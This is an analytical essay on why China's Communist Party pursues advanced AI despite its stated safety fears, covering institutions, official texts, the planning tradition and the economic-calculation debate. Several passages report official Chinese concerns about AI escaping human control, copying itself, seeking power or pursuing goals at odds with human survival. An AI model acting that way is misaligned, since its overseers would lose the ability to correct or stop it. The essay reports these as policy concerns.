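# Why the Chinese Communist Party might accept advanced AI despite safety concerns: planning, growth, surveillance, military and prestige motives

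## Who decides on AI in China, and which dangers they name

The Chinese Communist Party treats artificial intelligence as a national priority. Its leaders also describe AI as a serious danger to the public and to the Party's own rule. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told the Politburo, its top leadership body, that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". In September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on the threats that AI poses to China, and two months later the Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could come to threaten human survival. Over the same period the government continued a programme to bring AI into almost every part of the economy by 2030.

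Writers on Chinese politics usually give five reasons why leaders who name dangers of this size go ahead anyway: a planning tradition that favours large state-led technology programmes, the need for productivity as growth slows, surveillance and censorship, military power, and prestige. Rivalry with the United States affects all five. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. It excludes narrow tools such as face recognition, which raise problems of their own but which nobody expects to escape human control.

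Many Chinese officials would deny that pursuing advanced AI conflicts with their safety concerns. Yao (2025) gave the standard position in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, published in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*. It is that China means to seize the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against the risks of unchecked development. That may be sincere, and it may be right for many uses of AI, but it leaves open what officials do when they must choose between rapid progress and safety.

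### The bodies that decide

The Party rules as a Leninist party, a single disciplined organisation that claims the right to command the state, the army and the main levers of the economy. Scholars call the Party, together with the government, courts and army it directs, the Party-state. But the bodies inside it have different jobs and want different things from AI.

The Politburo, some two dozen senior officials under Xi, sets the general line but does not write technical standards or run laboratories. Roughly every six weeks it holds a study session, where a scholar lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. The state news agency, Xinhua, then publishes a summary, which lower officials use to learn what the leadership wants. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (Xinhua, 2025) summarizes the session on AI of 25 April 2025.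 In his speech at that session, Xi called on China to "win superiority in the field of AI", master high-end chips and basic software, and use AI to speed up research in every field.

The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the Party's line into programmes. Three of its bodies are the National Development and Reform Commission, which draws up economic plans, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees manufacturing and telecommunications, and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which looks after research. They share an interest in spreading the use of AI. The State Council's AI Plus programme of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to Cowhig's commentary in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). AI devices, agents and applications are to reach 70% penetration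 across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Officials responsible for meeting such targets have a reason to put adoption ahead of safety.

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates and censors the internet. Its officials want AI output to stay within the Party's political limits, and they have written much of the binding law on chatbots. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian spy service, and it works both at home and abroad. Its officers see AI as a weapon that foreigners can use against China, but also as a potentially very good tool for their own work.

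The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, commands the People's Liberation Army, which formally belongs to the Party, not the state. Its officers hope AI will bring more than better equipment. 李 (2026) argued in *军事论坛丨智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, an essay in the army's newspaper, that AI can change how the armed forces think about war through simulated campaigns, virtual training grounds and models that track how warfare is evolving.

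Provinces and cities supply much of the money and enthusiasm for AI, sometimes too much of both. In a speech at the Central Party School, which trains the Party's senior officials, Xi called AI an epochal technological transformation but warned provincial authorities not to treat it as a race in spending and subsidies, according to Telepolis' *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom*, a report on a Polish technology site. He told them to fit AI to local conditions and not to drop their existing industries for it. He probably gave these warnings because some provinces were already doing what he warned against.

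The companies building the models are DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Several of their leading figures met at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates part of what they said. Yao Shunyu of Tencent worried about obstacles to catching up: access to lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, a home market where businesses will not pay much for software, and a shortage of people ready to take very risky bets. He said Chinese researchers prefer "safer problems", meaning ones that somebody has already shown can be solved.

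By November some of the same companies were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese developers have come to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system that matches people across most intellectual work), but have not taken seriously the idea of systems far beyond people. If so, that would help explain why they find self-improvement plain rather than alarming. DeepSeek's Chen Deli is a partial exception. Vedomosti reports that he told a state-backed internet conference in November 2025 that AI might abolish most jobs within ten to twenty years and shake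 society to its foundations. He feared social upheaval, which could happen even if AI systems obeyed people.

The bodies that write most about AI's dangers are the ones responsible for guarding against threats. A minister of state security who finds that AI threatens state security may well be right, but he also stands to gain powers and staff if his colleagues believe him. An industry ministry's silence is equally weak evidence about the danger, since nobody has asked its officials to look for it.

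### What counts as evidence of a motive

Outsiders cannot observe the leadership's motives, but they can see what leaders say, what they fund, and what they choose when two of their goals conflict.

Speeches are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest, partly because officials repeat formulas. The security minister's essay of September 2026 opens by quoting Xi's instructions of April 2025, and its second point repeats Xi's calls to mobilise resources across the nation, rely on China's own efforts and put applications first. The essay is therefore not independent evidence for those priorities. Officials also tend to favour everything in their speeches. In a single address Xi endorsed basic research, chips, factories, tax policy, schools, safety and help for poorer countries. Such a list can show that growth, science or standing abroad matters to him, but not which of them he would give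 up for another.

Xinhua also varied its emphasis by audience. The headline of its Chinese summary of the April session mentioned self-reliance, applications and orderly development. *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), its report for foreign readers, has a milder headline but mentions self-reliance in the body. Neither version is false, but someone who read only the English headline would come away with a different idea of what the Politburo had met to discuss.

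A useful test of whether a statement reveals a motive is whether the speaker would have said the same thing without that motive. Xi would praise AI as a driver of industry if he wanted it mainly for growth, but also if he wanted it mainly for the army and thought growth was the better public justification. His praise therefore does little to show which motive is the main one. A phrase that no leader has used before can be more informative. Because officials borrow so much of their language from above, a new phrase may mean that an official has changed his mind or has permission to test an idea in public.

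Budgets and procurement notices are better evidence of motives than official statements, because they commit money. They can still mislead, since a province may spend on AI to please Beijing without any view of what the technology is for. Xi's complaint about subsidy races suggests that some provinces have done this. Police and military spending is also hard to see from outside.

The best evidence of how officials rank their goals comes from decisions where those goals conflict. A regulator may hold back a product that companies are eager to sell, or a ministry may allow one despite a risk that its own experts have described. Such conflicts are rare, however, and officials do not always recognise them at the time.

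### Two dangers behind one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may be about a model that doesn't follow its developers' instructions, a foreign spy with a capable model, or a rumour written by a chatbot. Translating the word as "safety" can make a document about spies seem to be about AI escaping human control.

Loss of control is the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Any developer faces this danger, including a loyal state laboratory. Political security is the Party's term for the safety of its own rule, institutions and ideology. AI endangers political security mostly when it works as intended for someone the Party sees as a threat, such as a foreign intelligence service, a dissident, or a fraudster who causes a panic.

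Even strong fear of AI's political dangers can lead a government to build it faster. If officials fear a flood of machine-written propaganda, better AI for their own censors and police is part of the remedy. But if they fear a system that nobody can stop, more powerful AI in anyone's hands makes the danger worse, at least until somebody learns how to control it.

In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, a study funded by the national social science fund, 张 and 徐 openly list AI's threats to the state's sovereignty over its networks, its ideology and its political system. They say AI may draw some users away from mainstream ideology and weaken the public's identification with the political order. They propose using AI's own technical strengths to protect political security and having both people and machines screen what recommendation algorithms show, neither of which requires the state to use less AI.

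The two dangers can overlap. If a chatbot produces a forbidden opinion that neither its maker nor its user sought, the maker has lost a small degree of control over it, and the Party will object to the opinion as well. Some of the same tests and filters would catch both problems. But a company can become very good at keeping a chatbot off forbidden subjects without learning much about how to stop a system that plans against the company.

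### The early warnings and the Politburo session of 2025

Chinese engineers were discussing loss of control some years before the recent official texts. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, 刘, 张 and colleagues (2021) warned that humanity might face major security risks once AGI arrives. They traced the risk to models whose reasoning people cannot interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to autonomous consciousness that people could not control. They proposed assessing such systems by capability, motive and behaviour, placing strict limits on their basic values, and training more researchers in the field. One of them, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo in October 2018 at its only earlier study session on AI. People the leadership listens to were therefore discussing the idea, but this does not show that the leadership had accepted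 it.

China wrote the Global AI Governance Initiative for foreign governments and announced it in October 2023 at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. The text, published on the Cyberspace Administration's public account (网信中国, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023), mentions risks that are hard to foresee, asks governments to give development and security equal weight, and lists controllability among the qualities that AI should have. It is much more specific about political danger, opposing the use of a lead in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation, or interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system and social order. That wording would suit a government that feared foreign influence over its own citizens.

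An official Chinese technical document first devoted a passage to loss of control in September 2024, when a national cybersecurity standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance issued its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Near the end of the second group, it describes AI that might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Most of the long list before this passage deals with flawed data, cyberattacks, fraud, bias and the use of AI to sway public opinion. The committee revised the framework in September 2025 and gave loss of control more prominence, adding the need to prevent it to the guiding principles.

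The framework is guidance, not law, but it gives engineers and regulators a list to work from. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (刘 and 徐, 2025), an academic account of what China does for AI safety worldwide, lists the wider measures: China is speeding up its own AI development, building a safety governance framework, promoting cooperation and supplying public goods. Faster development comes first and is treated as a contribution to safety. That makes sense if the main danger is depending on, or being weaker than, people who have better AI, though it will seem odd to someone who thinks of safety chiefly as preventing loss of control.

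Xi's remarks at the Politburo session of April 2025 rank highest among these texts because of his position. The session's official subject was the development and supervision of AI, in that order. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xinhua's summary addresses danger in the seventh of its eight paragraphs, after science, chips, industry, data, tax policy and schools. That paragraph mentions the "unprecedented opportunity" AI offers before the unprecedented risks.

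Xi did not say what the risks were. He may have meant runaway systems, subversion or unemployment; the summary fits any of them. He was more specific about what officials should do. He told them to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". The mention of emergency response matters because governments plan it for events they think could happen. But Xi asked nobody to slow down, and he wanted faster research as well as faster rule-making.

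The word "controllability" is also ambiguous. Earlier in the same speech, Xi called for AI hardware and software that are "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), a phrase officials use for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. In the speech it appears alongside domestic chips and basic software. When Xi calls for controllable AI, he may therefore mean that people can control it or that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers for it. He very likely wants both. Foreign readers who treat every use of the word as a sign of worry about loss of control will overestimate how often that worry is expressed.

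### Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026

The next major text appeared when the dangers of AI were in the news. On 8 September 2026 the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic, a US AI company, feared that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, carried a version of the story from the state-run *Global Times*, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). Chinese censors evidently allowed the subject, at least when the warnings came from Americans.

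Chen Yixin's essay followed on 13 September. Chen is minister of state security and secretary of the ministry's Party committee, and the most senior intelligence official to have set out the dangers at such length. The essay's title combines the two halves of the policy, building a strong security barrier for AI and promoting its sound and orderly development. He wrote for officials in official language, instructing them to study the general secretary's statements "fully, accurately, and comprehensively".

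Chen explains why China needs AI before he discusses any dangers. In Cowhig's translation, he calls it the "main arena of global technological competition" and a new field of rivalry among the major powers. He then draws eight points from Xi's statements. The first is that China must treat AI as a strategic industry. The second is that innovation is the driving force and security "the baseline requirement". Officials must therefore meet a minimum standard of security, but this point does not specify how fast they should go beyond it.

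*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen names six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Cowhig's summary stresses ideology, weapons and espionage. It also describes how AI can produce persuasive, varied and apparently human discourse cheaply enough for use on an industrial scale. The variety makes censorship harder, because ten thousand different posts promoting the same view are much harder to find than ten thousand copies of one post. According to the summary, networks spreading such discourse could eventually threaten the Party's leadership and governing position.

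Abroad, The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026) read Chen's essay mainly as a warning of an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thought that Beijing worried more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about a rogue machine doing so. She also noted that China had dismissed that month's American alarm as "fearmongering". Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, went further and called China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

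These readings fit the purpose of Chen's ministry. The head of a counter-intelligence service would be expected to put such concerns first, so the essay is better evidence of how the security apparatus sees AI than of how Xi weighs it. Chen told officials to speed up work on a system to prevent and control AI's security risks, and to use that system to promote AI's development. Rao reported the essay under a headline about Beijing rejecting American calls to slow down. The news item included both Chen's alarm and this refusal, with no apparent tension between them.

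### The *Qiushi* article and the dispute over it

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the journal in which the Party's Central Committee explains its theory and policy to members. According to jacquesthibs's summary, an article it published in mid-November 2026 warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This danger comes from the AI itself and doesn't require a foreign enemy to misuse it or citizens to be led astray. Among prominent official texts outside the technical guidance, the article describes loss of control most plainly, and the journal addresses the whole Party, not only engineers.

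The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" is ambiguous. The English term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that repeating this process would leave human intelligence far behind. The usual Chinese for Good's term is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. *Qiushi* instead printed 智能爆发, which can also mean an outburst or sudden surge, and some Chinese readers took it to mean an "intelligence burst". If they are right, the journal was saying only that AI was getting stronger very quickly, not adopting a specific theory of runaway self-improvement. The journal's words about conflicting goals and human survival stand on either reading, so the dispute is over how the journal thinks the disaster would happen, not whether it could.

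It is less clear whether the article marks a change of policy. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Xi's own speeches were less explicit, which supports Sheehan's view. In April 2025 Xi did not name the risks. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he asked for human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI. An official asking a superior for money and staff to address loss of control could quote the *Qiushi* article to more effect than either speech.

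Other readers take the article as the journal's own view and see no shift in policy behind it. They also have a case, because a theory journal can try out an idea that no leader has endorsed, and the leadership can easily drop it later. The article could also have been meant for a foreign audience, since it appeared a few days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, with AI among the subjects. jacquesthibs notes that the article does not call for slowing down. A change of policy would normally be accompanied by other signs, such as the same wording in a Politburo summary or a State Council document, or a new duty for the laboratories.

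The texts that came soon afterwards do not support the case for a shift. In late November, Fu Xiaoqiang, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the intelligence service, wrote a front-page article in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu complained that technology develops faster than institutions and that risks accumulate wherever no rule yet applies. None of the AI dangers he listed requires an AI system to have aims of its own. They were deepfakes, the manipulation of what people think, and biased algorithms, which could damage trust, alter the public's emotional state and interfere with the state's decisions.

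As a remedy, Fu proposed a national network that would use AI and large volumes of data from different state bodies and sectors to detect threats in technology, cyberspace, finance and biology in real time. He also wanted faster legislation on AI, stronger central Party leadership over national security, less dependence on foreign technology, and officials who prepare for the worst case. Fu acknowledged that AI can create and amplify risks as well as detect them. The network would be a very large AI system connected to much of the state, so someone chiefly worried about loss of control would want to know who could switch it off.

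The state newspaper *Global Times* was blunter when it replied to a *New York Times* opinion article of 23 November, which had predicted that China, too, would become alarmed by AI and clamp down on its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* dismissed the prediction as fiction, credited China with robust safety measures, and boasted that Chinese AI was advancing at a "fast, steady pace" while Americans argued over whether to slow down.

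## How the tradition of state planning favours AI

A Leninist party claims the right to direct the economy, so it has to show that it can do so well. Since 1920, Leninist parties have favoured large technical programmes as a way to show this. Such programmes produce visible results by a date the leaders can announce, and the Party can take the credit. Advanced AI fits the pattern because it needs electricity, chips and engineers in quantities that a state can assemble. Some Chinese writers also think AI could make central planning work. There is plenty of evidence that China's leaders see AI as the next such programme, but very little that they expect it to replace markets.

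### Power stations, bombs and satellites

In December 1920, with Russia in ruins after the civil war, Lenin presented an electrification plan to a congress of soviets and called it the Party's second programme (Lenin, 1920, *Communism is Soviet Power + Electrification of the Whole Country*). Two hundred scientists and engineers had worked out how much cement and brick the plan needed and put its cost at 1 to 1.2 billion gold roubles over at least ten years. Lenin admitted that the state did not have the gold. He argued for the plan on political as well as economic grounds, saying that small peasant farming kept capitalism alive in Russia and that only large-scale electrified industry could remove its base. He wanted the plan carried out "at all costs" and its deadline brought forward, and he hoped that engineers would do most of the talking at future congresses.

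China's leaders adopted Soviet state planning and brought in Soviet advisers. Their first five-year plan, for 1953 to 1957, centred on some 150 Soviet-aided projects and put most state investment into heavy industry. According to official figures, steel output roughly quadrupled. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials competing to please Beijing exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

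Chinese leaders prefer to recall the nuclear and satellite programme, known as "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), which survived the famine and the departure of Soviet experts in 1960. From 1962 a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could give orders to ministries, factories and the army. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. The programme was unusually well suited to planning because it had one customer, nobody had to sell the product, and foreigners had already proved it could be done. Advanced chips offer planners a similar target. The most capable AI systems offer one only while China is catching up, which is perhaps why Yao Shunyu of Tencent worries about his colleagues' preference for "safer problems".

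Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, returned to China in 1955 and led the country's early missile work. He later developed a theory of government from that experience. In a missile programme, a general design department divides the whole into parts, gives each institute its specification and settles conflicts between them. In 1978 Qian and two colleagues argued in a Shanghai newspaper that this "systems engineering" could also be applied to factories, ministries and society at large. He later proposed combining experts, data and computers in one system to handle social problems too complex to write as equations.

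Another missile scientist, Song Jian, applied control theory to China's population around 1980. On one assumption about births, his group used a computer to project a population of more than four billion by 2080, and the projections helped persuade the leadership to adopt the one-child policy. The arithmetic was sound, but the group treated the birth rate as a setting that officials could adjust, although it had already been falling steeply for a decade. They also left out the effects of enforcement on families and the sex ratio.

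### What the market reforms changed

After 1978 the Party dismantled most of its Soviet-style central planning. By the mid-1990s markets set most prices, and ministries no longer told most factories what to make or whom to supply. Five-year plans continued, but since 2006 their Chinese title has used a word closer to "outline programme" than to "plan". Planners also separate binding targets, which officials must meet, from targets they only expect the economy to reach.

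The Party kept its hold over people and capital. It appoints governors, mayors and the heads of the largest state companies and banks, and local governments control the supply of land. It also continued to pick technologies to support. In 1986 four senior scientists persuaded Deng Xiaoping to fund the 863 Programme, a national research effort whose fields included computing and automation. This approach is now called the new nationwide system (新型举国体制), under which the state concentrates money, firms and laboratories on chosen technologies but also relies partly on markets. Unlike the nuclear weapons programme, which could largely ignore costs, Chinese makers of chips and AI models eventually have to find buyers.

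China's planning system is good at building infrastructure. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes how Beijing moved electricity from the resource-rich west to the coast. The central government ordered the long-distance lines, state companies bore the costs, and eastern provinces had to take the power even when cheaper power was available. China built one 1,287-mile line in under three years, while a 732-mile American line took more than fifteen years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. The paper reports that since 2010 China has added about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and the United States about one.

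The cases chosen are well documented and have visible links to national strategy, so failures that officials preferred to forget are less likely to appear. China has also wasted a good deal of renewable power because its grid could not carry it. Still, electricity is one of the scarcest inputs to AI, and Chinese leaders have reason to think they can supply it by command.

### The dispute over economic calculation

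A state can build a power line more easily than it can decide whether the country needs it more than a railway or a hospital. Economists have argued for a century over whether a state can make such choices without markets, and supporters of AI planning have reopened the argument.

Mises (1920) made an early attack on socialist planning in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He granted that people in a socialist state could still trade consumer goods, and that the authorities could learn something about what people want when, for example, they swap one cigar for five cigarettes. But the state owns all the machines, mines and raw materials, so nobody exchanges them and they have no prices. A planner may know that the country wants more power and still be unable to tell whether damming a river costs less than extending a coal mine, because each project uses hundreds of other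 things and he has no common unit in which to add them.

Mises allowed for one exception, and it covers much of present-day China. A state enterprise surrounded by a market economy, which he called a socialist "oasis", can calculate properly because it can use the prices of the private firms around it. Managers of China's state firms buy steel, software and labour at prices that markets mostly set, so his argument applies fully to the China of 1957 but only weakly to China today. It applies somewhat more strongly where the state fixes the price of land, credit or power.

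In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the argument about planning from prices to knowledge. The facts a planner needs are never "given" to a single mind but are scattered among people who know of an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a worker with unused skills. Much of this knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians must group unlike things together to count them, and it is often out of date by the time anyone records it. Prices get around this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Hayek concluded that planners must somehow leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

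In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered critics of planning by proposing that a central board set prices by trial and error, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he judged even this method old-fashioned, because a computer could solve the simultaneous equations for balancing an economy in less than a second. He saw the market as a slow calculating machine that swings between boom and slump.

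Lange conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners had to check forecasts of consumer demand against actual sales. But he thought markets were especially bad at guiding long-term investment. Prices reflect what people want now, but a large investment changes what they want. For example, nobody wanted television sets before there was a television industry. Planners could instead choose an aim, such as the fastest growth of national income, and compute the "shadow prices" that scarce resources would have if the country pursued that aim. This part of Lange's argument is the closest to what Chinese officials do now, since they claim to know which industries China will need in fifteen years but rarely claim to know the right price of steel.

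### A plan with two goods

A hypothetical economy that makes only steel and coal shows what a computer can contribute to planning. Making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel (in tools, say) and 0.4 tonnes of coal. Making a tonne of coal uses up 0.3 tonnes of steel and 0.1 tonnes of coal. A planner writes these input coefficients as a table with one column for each industry, A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]]. Households, builders and exporters want 60 tonnes of steel and 30 of coal, so the final demand is d = (60, 30).

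Producing exactly 60 tonnes of steel and 30 of coal would not be enough, because the industries would use some of it themselves. Making those amounts takes another 21 tonnes of steel and 27 of coal, making these takes a further 12.3 and 11.1, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Total output x has to cover what the industries use, Ax, and what everyone else wants, d, so x = Ax + d. Rearranging gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the table that leaves any pair of numbers unchanged. Here (I − A)⁻¹ is [[0.9, 0.3], [0.4, 0.8]] divided by 0.6, so total output must be 105 tonnes of steel and 80 of coal.

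| | Used by steelworks | Used by mines | Final demand | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 21 | 24 | 60 | 105 |
| Coal | 42 | 8 | 30 | 80 |

Lange was right that this arithmetic is feasible, although with millions of goods it once looked hopeless. In a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev recalled a Soviet colleague's joke that planners would need 30,000 years, even with computers, to finish a properly balanced plan for the coming year. Solving a million such equations takes fewer than 10¹⁸ steps, which the fastest supercomputers can now do in about a second at full speed. It takes even fewer steps if most goods use few of the others.

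The same table can yield a kind of price. If a tonne of either good takes one hour of direct labour, the total, including the labour needed to make the inputs, is about 2.17 hours for steel and 1.83 for coal. A planner could use these figures to decide whether to save a little coal by using a little more steel. Mises had already objected that an hour of one kind of work is not worth an hour of another, and that labour is not the only scarce thing. Lange's shadow prices can include other scarce resources, provided that somebody measures those resources and sets the economy's goals.

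The coefficients are a bigger difficulty, because people report them and a faster computer would not correct false reports. Suppose the steelworks needs 0.4 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel, but its manager reports 0.5 to be safe. The computer now orders about 110.5 tonnes of steel and 94.7 tonnes of coal. The plan balances, but the steelworks gets 11 tonnes of coal it doesn't need. Now suppose it needs 0.5 and the manager reports 0.4 to look efficient. The computer orders 105 tonnes of steel and 80 tonnes of coal, as before. The steelworks burns 52.5 tonnes of coal instead of the planned 42, leaving only 19.5 tonnes for everyone else, who were promised 30.

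Managers in the Soviet Union had good reasons to misreport. Maltsev, a fierce critic of the system who had worked inside it, described planners who set each enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so enterprises earned more by spending more. Sensors can help because a furnace meter is harder to falsify than a manager's report, though someone still chooses where the meters go. A new product is even harder to plan for, because it has no column in the planners' table and its inventor can only guess what inputs it will need and who will want it.

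### Whether AI revives central planning

Jack Ma, the billionaire founder of the online retailer Alibaba, is the best-known Chinese advocate of planning by data. In late 2016 he began saying that the planned economy would make a comeback. In a translation by Mises Wire, a site hostile to planning, he says that people have thought the market economy excellent for a hundred years, but that the next three decades will bring a significant change. According to the Armenian site Yerepouni News, he reasoned that analysis of big data would let a state-run economy distribute resources efficiently, which it never could before. Alibaba has better data than most planners ever had, but that data records what people buy at market prices from competing shops, so a state that abolished the market would lose the source of the data.

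Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, made a socialist argument for the same idea in the *Washington Post* in 2018. He thought the public should own AI because in private hands it would concentrate wealth and destroy jobs. Under public ownership, he thought, a planned economy might actually work. In 2017, the economists Wang Binbin and Li Xiaoyan had proposed a milder "plan-oriented market economy", in which planners use data from platforms while markets keep operating.

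Chinese market economists quickly objected. Zhang Weiying of Peking University argued that entrepreneurs rely on judgement and imagination about future events, for which there is no data. Xu Chenggang, who has written widely on China's institutions, stressed incentives, arguing that a computer cannot make people report truthfully or work hard. Their objections match the worked plan's two weak points, new goods and misreporting managers.

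In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the American political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could leave an autocracy worse informed than before by reinforcing the regime's ideology at the expense of its understanding of the real world. They describe a loop in which officials distort any figure that affects their careers, a model learns from the distorted figures, leaders act on its output, and few people are free to point out the mistake. Farrell later admitted, in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), that the original article made "plausibility claims" rather than offering proof.

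He thought that Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in California, had supplied some. Yang took ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a Chinese company's political-sensitivity model. Because people censor themselves, the posts showed only what they dared to say in public, so models trained on them were bad at recognising what people might say in a crisis. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users wrote more freely, helped a lot. Yang tested censorship, not economic planning, but the same problem arises wherever people know that an answer may hurt them. It also applies to safety, since officials with adoption targets have little to gain by reporting that a new system behaves strangely.

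China's leaders have not publicly adopted Ma's claim. Since 2013 the Party's formula has been that markets play the "decisive role" in allocating resources and the government supplies what markets do not. In 2020 the central authorities listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour and capital, and told officials to build a market in it. That they are setting up exchanges to price data suggests they do not mean to replace prices with data. Xi does want officials to use AI for forecasting and administration, but the public record shows him steering industries, at great expense, while leaving most prices to buyers and sellers.

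### From a central target to a firm

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to be worth more than one trillion yuan a year. The plan called AI "a new focal point of international competition", according to Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025), a digest of its researchers' work on Chinese AI. It also listed market leadership among its basic principles. This ambition cannot be a reaction to ChatGPT, which came out years later, but the plan's drafters can hardly have been deciding whether to accept the risks of systems that did not yet exist.

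The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, keeps AI a priority. The Party's proposals for it, issued in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" in fields including chips and basic software, and for the full rollout of AI Plus. AI is one of several goals in the plan, and not the first. Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) interprets Xi's speech to senior officials on 20 January as making stronger manufacturing the overarching goal. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) instead puts AI at the centre of the strategy. Both readings can be right, because in Chinese plans AI is very often a means of making other things.

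Ministries then turn the target into programmes. After the 2017 plan, the science ministry appointed companies to lead a "national team". It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The list did not include large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, which suggests that planners had not foreseen their importance.

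Provinces and cities compete to carry out the programmes. In 2019 Zhejiang became the first province to introduce "chain leaders", senior local officials who each work with the heads of an industry to look after its supply chain, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Several local governments hand out compute vouchers, which pay part of a developer's bill for computing time. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the German China-research institute MERICS, puts the subsidy at 1 to 10 million yuan a year for each organisation, covering on average 10 to 30 percent of a purchase. That is enough to help a start-up but makes little difference to a company training the largest models.

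The state also invests and buys. For 2025, NDRC (2026), the planning commission's report to the legislature, lists 4.4 trillion yuan of new local special-purpose bonds, 1.3 trillion of ultra-long treasury bonds and 735 billion of investment from the central budget. This money mostly pays for things like roads, pipes and housing. The totals show how much investment officials can steer. AI gets a share, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

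According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese planners have wanted self-reliance in chips since 1986, long before American export controls made it urgent. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024 from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies. It buys shares in chip-makers and their suppliers and is supposed to earn a return. In January 2025 the Big Fund's third phase helped to set up a separate 60 billion yuan AI fund. The state also creates demand for Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

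A national computing network links the data centres. Under "Eastern Data, Western Computing", launched in 2022, planners designated eight hubs so that data from the crowded coast could go to inland provinces with cheap land and power. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation attribute some of the choices of hub to political patronage. The poor southern province of Guizhou was probably chosen because influential officials backed it, among them Li Zhanshu, later Xi's chief of staff. The researchers doubted that the network would rival American cloud computing in size, but expected it to make good use of renewable power.

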